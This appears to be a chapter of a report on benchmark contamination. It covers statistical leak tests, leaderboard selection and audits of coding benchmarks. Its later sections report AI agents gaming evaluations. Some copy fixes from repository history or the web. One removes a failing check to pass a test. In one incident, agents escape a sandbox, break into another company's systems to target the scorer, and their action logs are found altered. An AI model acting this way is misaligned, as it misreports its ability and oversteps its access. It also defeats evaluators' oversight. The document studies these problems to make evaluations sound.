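Rewording only the old items doesn't separate contamination from sensitivity to wording. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), researchers replaced direct wording in 100 MMLU questions with indirect references. The accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The models may have memorised the original wording, but indirect questions may also be harder to understand. Rewording new questions in the same way would give a baseline:

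extra loss on old items = (old, original − old, reworded) − (new, original − new, reworded)

A positive result suggests that the models benefited from familiar wording on the old test. A result near zero doesn't rule out contamination, because models can sometimes use a memorised answer after the wording changes, as the experiments with rephrased training data showed.

In the invented study of deceptive answers, the team could write 40 new scenario families and score the probes from all 32 layers on both the old and the new stories. Suppose AUROC falls by 0.04 on average across layers, but by 0.09 at the layer the team chose on its old test set. If the new stories are harder by the same amount for every layer, the extra 0.05 estimates how much choosing the layer on the test set inflated the score. The average drop of 0.04 could come from harder stories or from contamination. To tell these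 apart, the team could repeat the comparison on a model whose training ended before the borrowed stories went online.

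## Statistical tests for contamination in a finished model

A newly written test can show that an old score is too high, but it takes a lot of work and doesn't establish which of several possible causes is responsible. Membership inference takes less work: researchers use a model's output to infer whether a given text was in its training data.

### Overlap, completion and likelihood

If the training data is public, a researcher can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test. A match doesn't always mean the test leaked. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading benchmark that takes its passages from Wikipedia. Any training data that includes Wikipedia will contain matches, even if it doesn't include the questions. The search also misses rephrased items, as the experiments with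 rewritten test questions showed.

Contamination can be tested without the training data by asking a model to complete truncated items, as was done to expose Qwen2.5's memory of MATH-500, but this only works if the model has memorised an item almost word for word. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models the first 50 tokens of various documents and measured how much of the next 50 they reproduced. With a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of unseen text collections, the method detected only 51 of the 129 cases where a model had seen a collection.

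Likelihood scores use the probability that a model assigns to each token of a text. Unseen text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very improbable, and memorised text should contain fewer. Min-K% therefore averages the log-probabilities of the K% least probable tokens. A later version, Min-K%++, first adjusts each token's log-probability for what else the model could have written at that position:

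token score = (log p − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log p over the model's own predictions for the next token. A token with a probability of 0.1 scores −3 if the model gave the other 0.9 to a single alternative. It scores +3 if the model spread the other 0.9 evenly over 90 alternatives, because the token was then ten times as probable as any of them.

These scores are very weak evidence about a single text. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026; not the Braun who studied steering vectors) reproduces published results for models whose training data contained one or two planted copies of a benchmark. Min-K% had AUROCs of 0.475 and 0.496, no better than chance.

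Averaging scores over a whole benchmark gives more evidence than testing a single text. Suppose seen texts score 0.05 standard deviations higher than unseen ones on average. The AUROC for single texts is then 0.51, but the average over 1,000 independent texts separates a seen set from an unseen one with an AUROC of 0.87. But averaging magnifies a small difference in style between the two sets just as much.

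### The order test

Oren and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing a benchmark with itself. Benchmarks usually circulate as a file with the items in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may have learned that order. The simplest version of their test has three steps:

1. Join the items in their published order and compute the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
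2. Shuffle the items m times and compute the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions with a higher log-probability than the published one, and compute p = (1 + count)/(m + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the dataset. The test also assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the benchmark's creators made the file. If both hold, the published order is statistically equivalent to a random shuffle, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 versions. The test then has at most a 5% chance of producing a p-value of 0.05 or less. The difficulty, date and style of the items can't cause a false alarm, because every version contains the same items.

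Very small p-values would take billions of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into shards of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each shard. For shard i they compute

sᵢ = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

and use a t-test to check whether the average of sᵢ is above zero. With 50 shards, an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t is 2/(5/√50) = 2.8 and p is about 0.003. This version is only approximately valid and assumes independent items, but the published order no longer has to beat nearly every shuffle. It only has to be consistently better than average.

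To see what the test could detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 items or fewer. The test missed all three sets planted once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven planted 10 or more times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a second experiment, detection became fairly reliable at about four copies.

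Real benchmark files aren't always exchangeable. If the team in the invented study of deceptive answers published its prompts family by family, each prompt about the car dealer would be easier for a model to predict after the previous ones. A model that had never seen the file would then assign the published order a higher probability than the shuffled orders. Shuffling whole families while keeping the prompts inside each family in order would avoid this false positive if the order of the families was arbitrary.

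Oren and colleagues had the same difficulty with MMLU, which consists of 57 files. They excluded 14 because the test flagged them even in models that couldn't have trained on MMLU. They recommend that benchmark creators shuffle their items before release and state that they did.

An audit of four open models on eight benchmarks found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was p = 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a science test. With about 30 tests, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below roughly 0.0016, so this result is borderline, and the paper doesn't present it as proof.

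### Text-only classifiers that match the detectors

To evaluate a detector, researchers need texts from inside and outside a model's training data. For most models, they have had to guess which texts were in the training data and then collect similar ones from elsewhere, often from after the training cutoff. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight evaluation datasets with simple classifiers that used the text but never queried a model. On all eight, the classifiers scored at least as well as the best published detector.

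| Dataset | What gives the label away | Measure | Best detector | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | Dates and topics | Seen texts detected, 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | A change in the files' headers | Seen texts detected, 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Characters that a translation program rarely writes | Seen texts detected, 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
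| BookMIA (book extracts) | Publication date, authors | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, February and March 2023 | Topics of the month | Seen texts detected, 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA's seen texts come from before 2017 and its unseen texts from after 2022. A rule that only checked whether a text mentioned a date in 2023 or later detected 52.3% of the seen texts, more than the best detector did. Matching books by original publication date in the Gutenberg dataset didn't fully solve the problem, because a link in the header ended in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in newer ones.

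Some of the comparisons are weaker than the paper's title suggests. On three of the eight datasets, the text-only classifier led by less than one percentage point. On BookMIA, books by the same authors appeared in both the classifier's fitting data and its test data. When Das and colleagues split the data so that no author appeared in both, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.803, below the best detector's. Most of their classifiers also learned from labelled examples of both sets, while Min-K% is a fixed formula. As with word counts and probes, a high text-only score doesn't show that the detector relied on the text.

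An evaluation still can't show that a detector finds memorisation if the dates in the data are enough to reveal the answer. Many detectors scored highly for reasons unrelated to contamination. Das and colleagues recommend testing detectors on models whose developers split the data at random before training, such as those trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set.

### Correcting a probe for wording

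Another approach fits a probe to separate suspect items from reference items that the model hasn't seen, then subtracts the accuracy of a text-only control from the probe's accuracy. Braun found that this correction can depend on how many features the control has. On simulated activations with no contamination, the false-positive rate was 0.03 with 96 features, 0.53 with 400 and 0.99 with 1,200. A larger control needs more data to find the direction that separates the two sets, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison.

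Braun's own protocol compares layers with each other using weights that sum to zero, so subtracting the same control score from every layer doesn't change the result. But differences in wording may be easier to detect at some layers than at others, so the protocol also subtracts a baseline computed from two halves of the reference set, neither of which contains suspect items. In simulations, this kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

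The protocol did less well on real models. Braun applied it to models from Oren and colleagues, who had planted 7 or 50 copies of a random half of PIQA, a test of physical common sense, in the training data. A text-only classifier could tell the two halves apart with only about 51% accuracy. One of four comparisons, on the model with 7 copies, gave p = 0.0075, but the model with 50 copies gave no significant result.

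The baseline varied 1.31 times as much as the null distribution in this comparison. Including that variation makes the null distribution √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as wide. This reduces a result from 2.4 to 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and Braun's corrected p-value is 0.0745. By contrast, the order test detected 50 copies of PIQA with a p-value too small for the software to represent. A negative result from this probe is therefore very weak evidence that a model is clean.

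### Detecting contamination without probabilities

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, which rules out both likelihood scores and the order test. Lau and colleagues designed a method that needs only the model's text. They ask for the next token of a document twice, once with the document alone and once after three similar documents from the same dataset. For unseen text, the extra documents often turn a wrong prediction into a right one. For memorised text, they more often disrupt a prediction that was already right. The contamination score is

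score = right-to-wrong changes/all changes

They check up to 16 positions in each of 100 documents, which takes at most 3,200 queries per dataset.

In the main experiment, the unseen collections were mostly newer than the models' training data, so the test had the weakness that Das and colleagues describe. Lau and colleagues checked this with a text-only classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.718. They then fine-tuned models on randomly chosen collections, which removes any systematic link between exposure and style. In the table, zlib is a likelihood score adjusted for how well the text compresses, and CoDeC is a related method that measures how extra documents change token probabilities.

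| Method | Needs probabilities | AUROC, original training data | AUROC, random exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' method | No | 0.952 | 0.858 |
| Completing truncated text | No | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Min-K% | Yes | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| zlib | Yes | 0.759 | 0.550 |
| CoDeC | Yes | 0.961 | 0.951 |

The method still works with random exposure, but its large lead over Min-K% disappears. The second column may overstate how well Min-K% works, because fine-tuning concentrates a model's exposure on a few collections, which favours likelihood scores. The fall in zlib's score suggests that zlib had partly been detecting differences between the collections.

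A smaller experiment varied exposure and style separately. GSM8K and a set of programming problems are so different that a text-only classifier separates them perfectly. When a model had trained on both or neither, the contamination scores barely separated the two sets (AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.51). When it had trained on only one, that set scored higher, with an AUROC of about 0.95 in either case. This is good evidence that the score responds to exposure.

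At a threshold meant to flag 5% of unseen collections, the method flagged one in 9 of 179 tests. Six of those nine false alarms came from testing the same collection of 2025 patents on 11 models. An auditor with an unusual kind of text therefore can't count on a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The audits of commercial models were inconclusive. Scores for Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models didn't clearly separate older datasets from texts written in 2026. Two Claude models usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, which made their scores meaningless. Claude Opus 4.5 got the maximum contamination score on MATH-500 because of three changed predictions in a single document.

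### Choosing items that several models haven't seen

Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, start from the opposite null hypothesis, that at least one of the models trained on the item. Rejecting it means keeping the item in a shared, cleaned benchmark. They take m calibration items that every model is known to have trained on, and compute for each candidate and each model

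p = (1 + number of calibration items that look no more familiar than the candidate)/(m + 1)

where "familiar" refers to a score such as Min-K%++. They then take the largest p-value over all the models. If one of the models did train on the item, that model's p-value is valid by itself, and the largest can only be higher. A standard procedure for multiple tests then chooses a cutoff that limits the expected share of contaminated items in the cleaned benchmark.

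The largest of many p-values is rarely small, so this basic version can discard many clean items. Liu and colleagues correct for that by estimating how the largest p-value is distributed among contaminated items. In a simulation with four models and a target of at most 10% contaminated items, their method gave 3.8%. Cleaning the benchmark separately for each model and keeping only the items that passed for all of them gave 36.6%. In experiments that each used 16 fine-tuned versions of one model, the correction raised the share of clean items kept from 9.4% to 44.7% for Pythia-6.9B, but only from 87.2% to 93.9% for GPT-NeoX-20B.

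The guarantee for the corrected version holds only as the number of candidates grows, and it relies on assumptions about the distribution of the p-values. It also requires the calibration items to be exchangeable with the contaminated candidates, which is hard to arrange. Liu and colleagues suggest taking calibration items from well-known public training sets and matching them on topic and length. But a model may have seen those items hundreds of times and a leaked test item only once, so the leaked item would look less familiar and could pass as clean. The method also covers only exact copies, so paraphrases could remain in the cleaned benchmark.

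### What positive and negative results support

A positive order test is strong evidence that a model's training included the benchmark file, if the file's order was arbitrary. A positive result from the other detectors is convincing only if a text-only comparison of the same two sets of texts scores close to chance. Its reliability also depends on how common leaks are. Lau and colleagues' method detected 90% of seen collections and flagged 5% of unseen ones. At those rates, if one in ten of the benchmarks an auditor checks had leaked, about 67% of the flagged ones would be real leaks, compared with 95% if half had leaked.

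Even when a leak is certain, the score may not be inflated, as the experiments with leaks planted in BERT's training data showed. Measuring any inflation requires new test items or a comparable model trained without the leak.

A negative result rules out only leaks of the kind and size that the test can detect. The order test can miss a single copy of the benchmark file, and it can't detect paraphrases or items that leaked one at a time. Later training can also weaken the signals that all these tests rely on. On GSM8K, the order test gave p = 0.507 for Mistral-7B, yet almost every Mistral model scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Items may have leaked in a form that the test can't detect, or none may have leaked.

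## Audits of published papers, public benchmarks and agent evaluations

The methods described so far mostly check one probe, benchmark or model at a time. An audit applies the same check to many papers or test items, so it can estimate how common an error is. How widely the estimate applies depends on how the auditors chose those papers or items.

### Counts of errors in published papers

The best-known count of papers that selected and tested on the same data comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. In 42% of them, at least one analysis picked out part of the data, such as the brain region with the strongest response, and then measured the effect in the same data. Another 14% gave too little information to tell. The papers were chosen by journal and year, not because they looked suspicious,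 so 42% is a reasonable estimate for brain-imaging papers in those journals at the time. It doesn't mean that 42% of the conclusions were wrong, because the flawed analysis was not always the main one.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, calls this error circular analysis. In its example, researchers find that a treatment doesn't change the average activity of a group of neurons, so they split the neurons by their activity before the treatment. Suppose every neuron fires 10 times a second throughout, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2. The half with the lower first readings will average 8.4 before the treatment and 10 after it, while the other half will fall from 11.6 to 10, so the treatment will seem to have opposite effects on the two halves even though it has no effect on either.

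Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, counted how often papers made a related error, treating dependent observations as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers did this, and another 36% may have but gave too few details to tell. One issue is a small sample, but the 36% shows that poor reporting can hide more errors than an audit finds.

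The broadest survey is by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers in total, and distinguished eight types. Most have a close equivalent in a probe study:

| Type of leakage | Example from a probe study |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Reporting the score on the prompts used to fit the probe |
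| Preprocessing on all the data | Finding the main directions of variation in the activations before setting the test prompts aside |
| Feature selection on all the data | Choosing attention heads partly by their scores on the test prompts |
| Duplicates | The same prompt in the fitting and test data |
| Illegitimate features | A file name that begins with "dec" |
| Temporal leakage | Predicting an event from text written after it |
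| Dependence between fitting and test data | Prompts from one scenario family on both sides |
| Unrepresentative test data | Testing only on crude, obvious lies |

The second type is easy to overlook because it doesn't use the labels. *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* cites a warning that some brain-imaging papers may have made this mistake by reducing the dimensions of the whole dataset before splitting it.

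Researchers believed that complex models were far better at predicting civil wars than logistic regression, a simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed these studies, and once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better. Leakage had changed the conclusion as well as the scores. The 294 known cases don't show what share of papers have leakage, because there is no total to divide by. A field with many cases may only have had more people looking for them.

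Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, so their findings can be stated as percentages of a known total. They drew the benchmarks from the proceedings of leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, so the percentages describe benchmarks in conference papers, which are not necessarily the ones that companies cite most. They also relied on what each article reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its article offers no evidence of validity.

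None of these surveys covered probes or steering vectors. The closest thing to a count for probes comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who found that all eight earlier lie-detection probes failed at least one of their three tests. The eight were not a random sample of published lie detectors, and the tests covered only one kind of confound. Had the sample been random, the true failure rate would probably be above 69%. The many flawed probe studies described earlier can't be used to estimate a rate either, because a study with an instructive flaw is more likely to attract a critique.

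### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Circular selection can also happen on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6% of the time.

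Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. (This is not the Singh who planted answers to coding tasks.) They collected comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025 and used them to identify 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested before it launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company could test many variants privately and publish the score of only one.

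If the k variants are equally good, the published score is the highest of k noisy scores. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. They do, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the intervals overlap. The intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

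LMArena made a stronger objection to the paper's simulation. The paper's summary says that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while its main text says that 20 variants raise it by about 50. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on the spread of the simulated models' scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best-of-k calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14.

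Votes cast after the release are a fresh test, so the gain from luck shrinks as they accumulate. If the operator pools old and new votes, the gain has halved once there are as many new votes as old ones. LMArena promised that if a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. With pooling, a model that had 2,000 votes before release would still have about half of its lucky gain when the label comes off.

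When variants really differ, the one that users prefer may be better only by the Arena's standards. LMArena regards choosing a variant by user preference as a proper use of its site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an offline test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the Arena itself.

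The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues say LMArena told only a few preferred companies about private testing. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and any company could submit variants if the site had capacity. Both sides have a stake, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it. The software developer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first replies for not addressing the main point, that companies could pick the best of many scores and leave the others unpublished.

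### Flawed tests and memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code from before the fix. The model must write a change that passes hidden tests, some of which check the fix while others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified.

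OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description left out. The other flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems.

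The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audited tasks were ones that a good model kept failing, and those are more likely to have unfair tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which would be the true rate if the other 362 had no flaws, but the auditors didn't check them. Checking a random sample of the 362 would help. If 50 randomly chosen tasks had no flaws, the auditors could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the 362 were flawed, and so that the overall rate was below about 21%.

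OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced a fix or part of a task description word for word at least once.

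GPT-5 had the solutions when it asked the questions, so its questions could have revealed some of the solutions. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the published examples. In its published account, OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised.

Unfair tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, so the two errors can partly cancel. Let b be the share of tasks with unfair tests, a the share of the other tasks that the model solves, and g the share of the unfair ones that it passes anyway. Then

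score = (1 − b)·a + b·g

Suppose 82 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are unfair (b = 16.4%). A model that solves 90% of the fair tasks and none of the unfair ones scores 75.2%. A weaker model that solves 85% of the fair tasks, but has memorized enough to pass 31 of the unfair ones, scores 77.3%. The weaker model ranks higher, and neither score looks suspicious by itself.

OpenAI concludes that progress on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflects exposure to the benchmark during training. The audit makes this plausible for the most recent gains, since the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But the audit doesn't measure how much of that rise came from exposure.

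### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

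Unlike the 59.4% figure, this is a share of the whole benchmark. It could still be too low, because the 445 unflagged tasks were counted as sound without a closer look.

Some of the broken tasks lower scores and others raise them. Good models fail when tests are too strict or descriptions are vague or misleading. Incomplete fixes can pass when tests check too little. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents.

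*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audits every task and estimates that models can't fairly solve 15–24% of them. It counts only tasks that are too vague or too strictly tested. OpenAI's two reviews give higher totals because they also count tasks whose tests check too little. Without those tasks, the reviews give about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the post's range. The post is one person's audit, so this agreement is only modest support.

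If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, because its score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Tests that check too little could explain about 69 of these. At least 36 passes were therefore on tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading descriptions. The model may have guessed the missing details, remembered them from training, or looked up the original fix during the test.

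### Fixes that agents find during the test

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run commands, read files or search the web. SWE-bench takes its bugs from real projects, so every fix is already public. Agents have found these fixes on the web and in the project's version history, which records every change to the code. In some official test environments, that history still included changes made after the bug report.

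*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites public reports from 2025 of this problem in both SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms it for SWE-bench and shows that it can also affect training. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-32B for passing tests in the uncorrected environments, the model tended to pass them by reading later changes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used exposed solutions through the history or web search. Its researchers removed the history leak before their own tests and found no significant use of leaked solutions in those runs.

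*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) compared scores in open test environments with scores in sealed ones, which removed the history before each attempt and blocked almost all network access. SWE-bench Multilingual is a related benchmark with several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Open | Sealed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
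| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Leaks in the test environment exaggerated the progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Opus 4.8 led by 14.8 points in the open environment but by only 6.0 in the sealed one.

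Jain also had an AI agent read the records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. The share of the score that depended on retrieval was probably smaller, because these attempts cover about 55% of all tasks, yet sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points. If sealing didn't affect the other tasks, the model could solve about three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without doing so.

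The drop isn't a perfect measure of the leak either. Sealing the environment may also have removed documentation that a programmer could legitimately use, which would make the drop too large. Sealing also can't remove fixes that the model memorised in training. Jain adds that the gaps depended on the prompt, and that agents looked for fixes more often when told to work without stopping. He works for Cursor, which makes Composer 2.5 and promotes its own private benchmark, although Composer 2.5 had the largest drop.

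An earlier audit found far fewer cases. In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search the records of its past agent tests, and had people check the successful cases. Among 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found two in which o3 had used a later version of the code. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 had found the solution online in three cases and o3 in one. Unsuccessful attempts at shortcuts were much more common.

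The difference from Jain's result could be due to newer models, other benchmarks or different prompts. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases and that the number of attempts varied between models, so readers can't use its results to rank models by how often they look up answers.

CAISI keeps these cases separate from grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that were not real fixes, such as removing a check that was failing. Better tests might have prevented this, but sealing the environment would not have, because the agent didn't need to look up a solution.

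The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the repository history. After the change, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Leaked fixes may not fully explain this shift. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and at least 64 on the other tests, so replacing that benchmark could raise its overall score whatever the reason for the low result.

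### Removing leaked answers from a web-search test

A test of web search can't block the web. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, and an agent should find them by research rather than from a page that discusses the benchmark. In March 2026, Anthropic updated the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check of the records. In a multi-agent set-up, the check flagged 11 questions that the model had answered in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

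Counting all 11 answers as wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. Anthropic used that simpler rule for a single-agent set-up, where counting three flagged answers as wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reran another 11 flagged questions. The model got five of them right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

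These corrections are small, but they cover only the cases the check detected. The improved check found answers that the original one missed, so a later check might find more.

### Why each test run needs its own check

When a model answers only from memory, contamination depends on its training data. An agent can find answers during the test, so contamination also depends on which files, tools and network access it has and whether it uses them. The same model's score can therefore be inflated in one laboratory but not in another.

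*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by which safeguards fail to stop them. Keeping the test questions private prevents only the most direct kind, in which the questions themselves enter the training data. It doesn't help if someone wrote a private medical test from published case reports and the model trained on those reports. Newly written questions have the same weakness if their sources or answers were already in the training data. Even if nothing leaked in training, an agent may find the answers online during the test. A benchmark's creators therefore can't guarantee that every score is free of leaks. Whoever runs the test has to record what the agent could access and check what it did.

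Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. The company running the test first said that the agents had obtained solutions this way, but an independent investigation found that they had been targeting the scoring program. The records of the agents' actions had also been altered, so reading them would not have been enough to establish what happened. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the boundary of the environment separately. They also caution that one incident, in a test with deliberately relaxed safeguards, doesn't show how often this happens.

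Reports of scores rarely include enough information to rule out all these leaks. Angulo and colleagues classified contamination into five types and had two outside coders examine 20 research papers and 21 documents from seven organisations that release models or evaluations. None of the 41 documents addressed all five types, and only 13% stated how much effort went into getting the best performance from the model, such as the number of attempts it had.

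The two coders often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. Their agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the questions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell below the threshold set in advance on questions including whether a document dealt with answers found during the test. They disagreed mostly about when a question applied to a document, and less about what the document said.

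## Sealed final sets and a full protocol for a probe or steering study

Auditors usually find errors only after people have published the scores and used them to compare models. A team can prevent one common error, choosing settings by their test scores, with a sealed final set, which is data the team makes inaccessible before the study begins and evaluates on once, at the end.

### Before and after the opening

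Someone who doesn't work on the probe, such as a colleague in another group, should hold the final set. Before anyone opens it, the team gives this person a dated plan that fixes everything the score could depend on. The plan covers the model version, the prompt template, the layer and tokens where the team reads activations, the steering strength, the judge's instructions, the rule for excluding garbled answers, the baselines, and the result that would count as a success.

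The holder records a hash of the sealed file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), runs the team's program, and logs the date, the program's version and every number it prints. Trying the program on the selection set first should expose most bugs. If it still crashes before printing a score, the team can fix it and try again, but the holder should log the crash.

If the probe fails, the team reports the failure. The team can then use the errors to improve the probe, but the prompts that produced them become part of the selection set. Suppose success means a score that a worthless probe reaches only 5% of the time. If a team tries five unrelated worthless probes on the same prompts, the chance of at least one success is 23%, and learning from each failure can raise it further. The next version of the probe therefore needs to be tested on new scenario families. Methods like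 the Ladder limit how much each test reveals about the final set, but they provide almost no guarantee for sets this small.

### Ways of keeping a benchmark sealed

A few hundred prompts on a colleague's computer are easy to seal, but benchmarks are harder to seal because their creators want them used to test many companies' models.

The weakest protection is a canary string, a long random code that the creators put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. The code also helps detect leaks, because a model that can reproduce it has almost certainly been trained on text that includes it. Canary strings don't prevent a leak if developers don't filter for them, and they neither prevent nor reveal one if someone copies the questions to another page without the code.

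Encryption protects a test set even if model developers take no precautions. In 2023, Alon Jacovi and colleagues urged benchmark creators to stop uploading test data in plain text. Creators can post the key next to the encrypted file, so any researcher can open the test but a web crawler collects only unreadable text. The protection ends when somebody posts the decrypted questions, and an agent that can browse the web and run code might use the key to decrypt the file during a test.

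A third party can instead keep the items and run the tests. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a system in which a trusted party hosts the model, or a secure computing environment brings the model and the test together. They object that companies often can't share model weights, that testing becomes less frequent and more expensive, and that outsiders find the results harder to verify.

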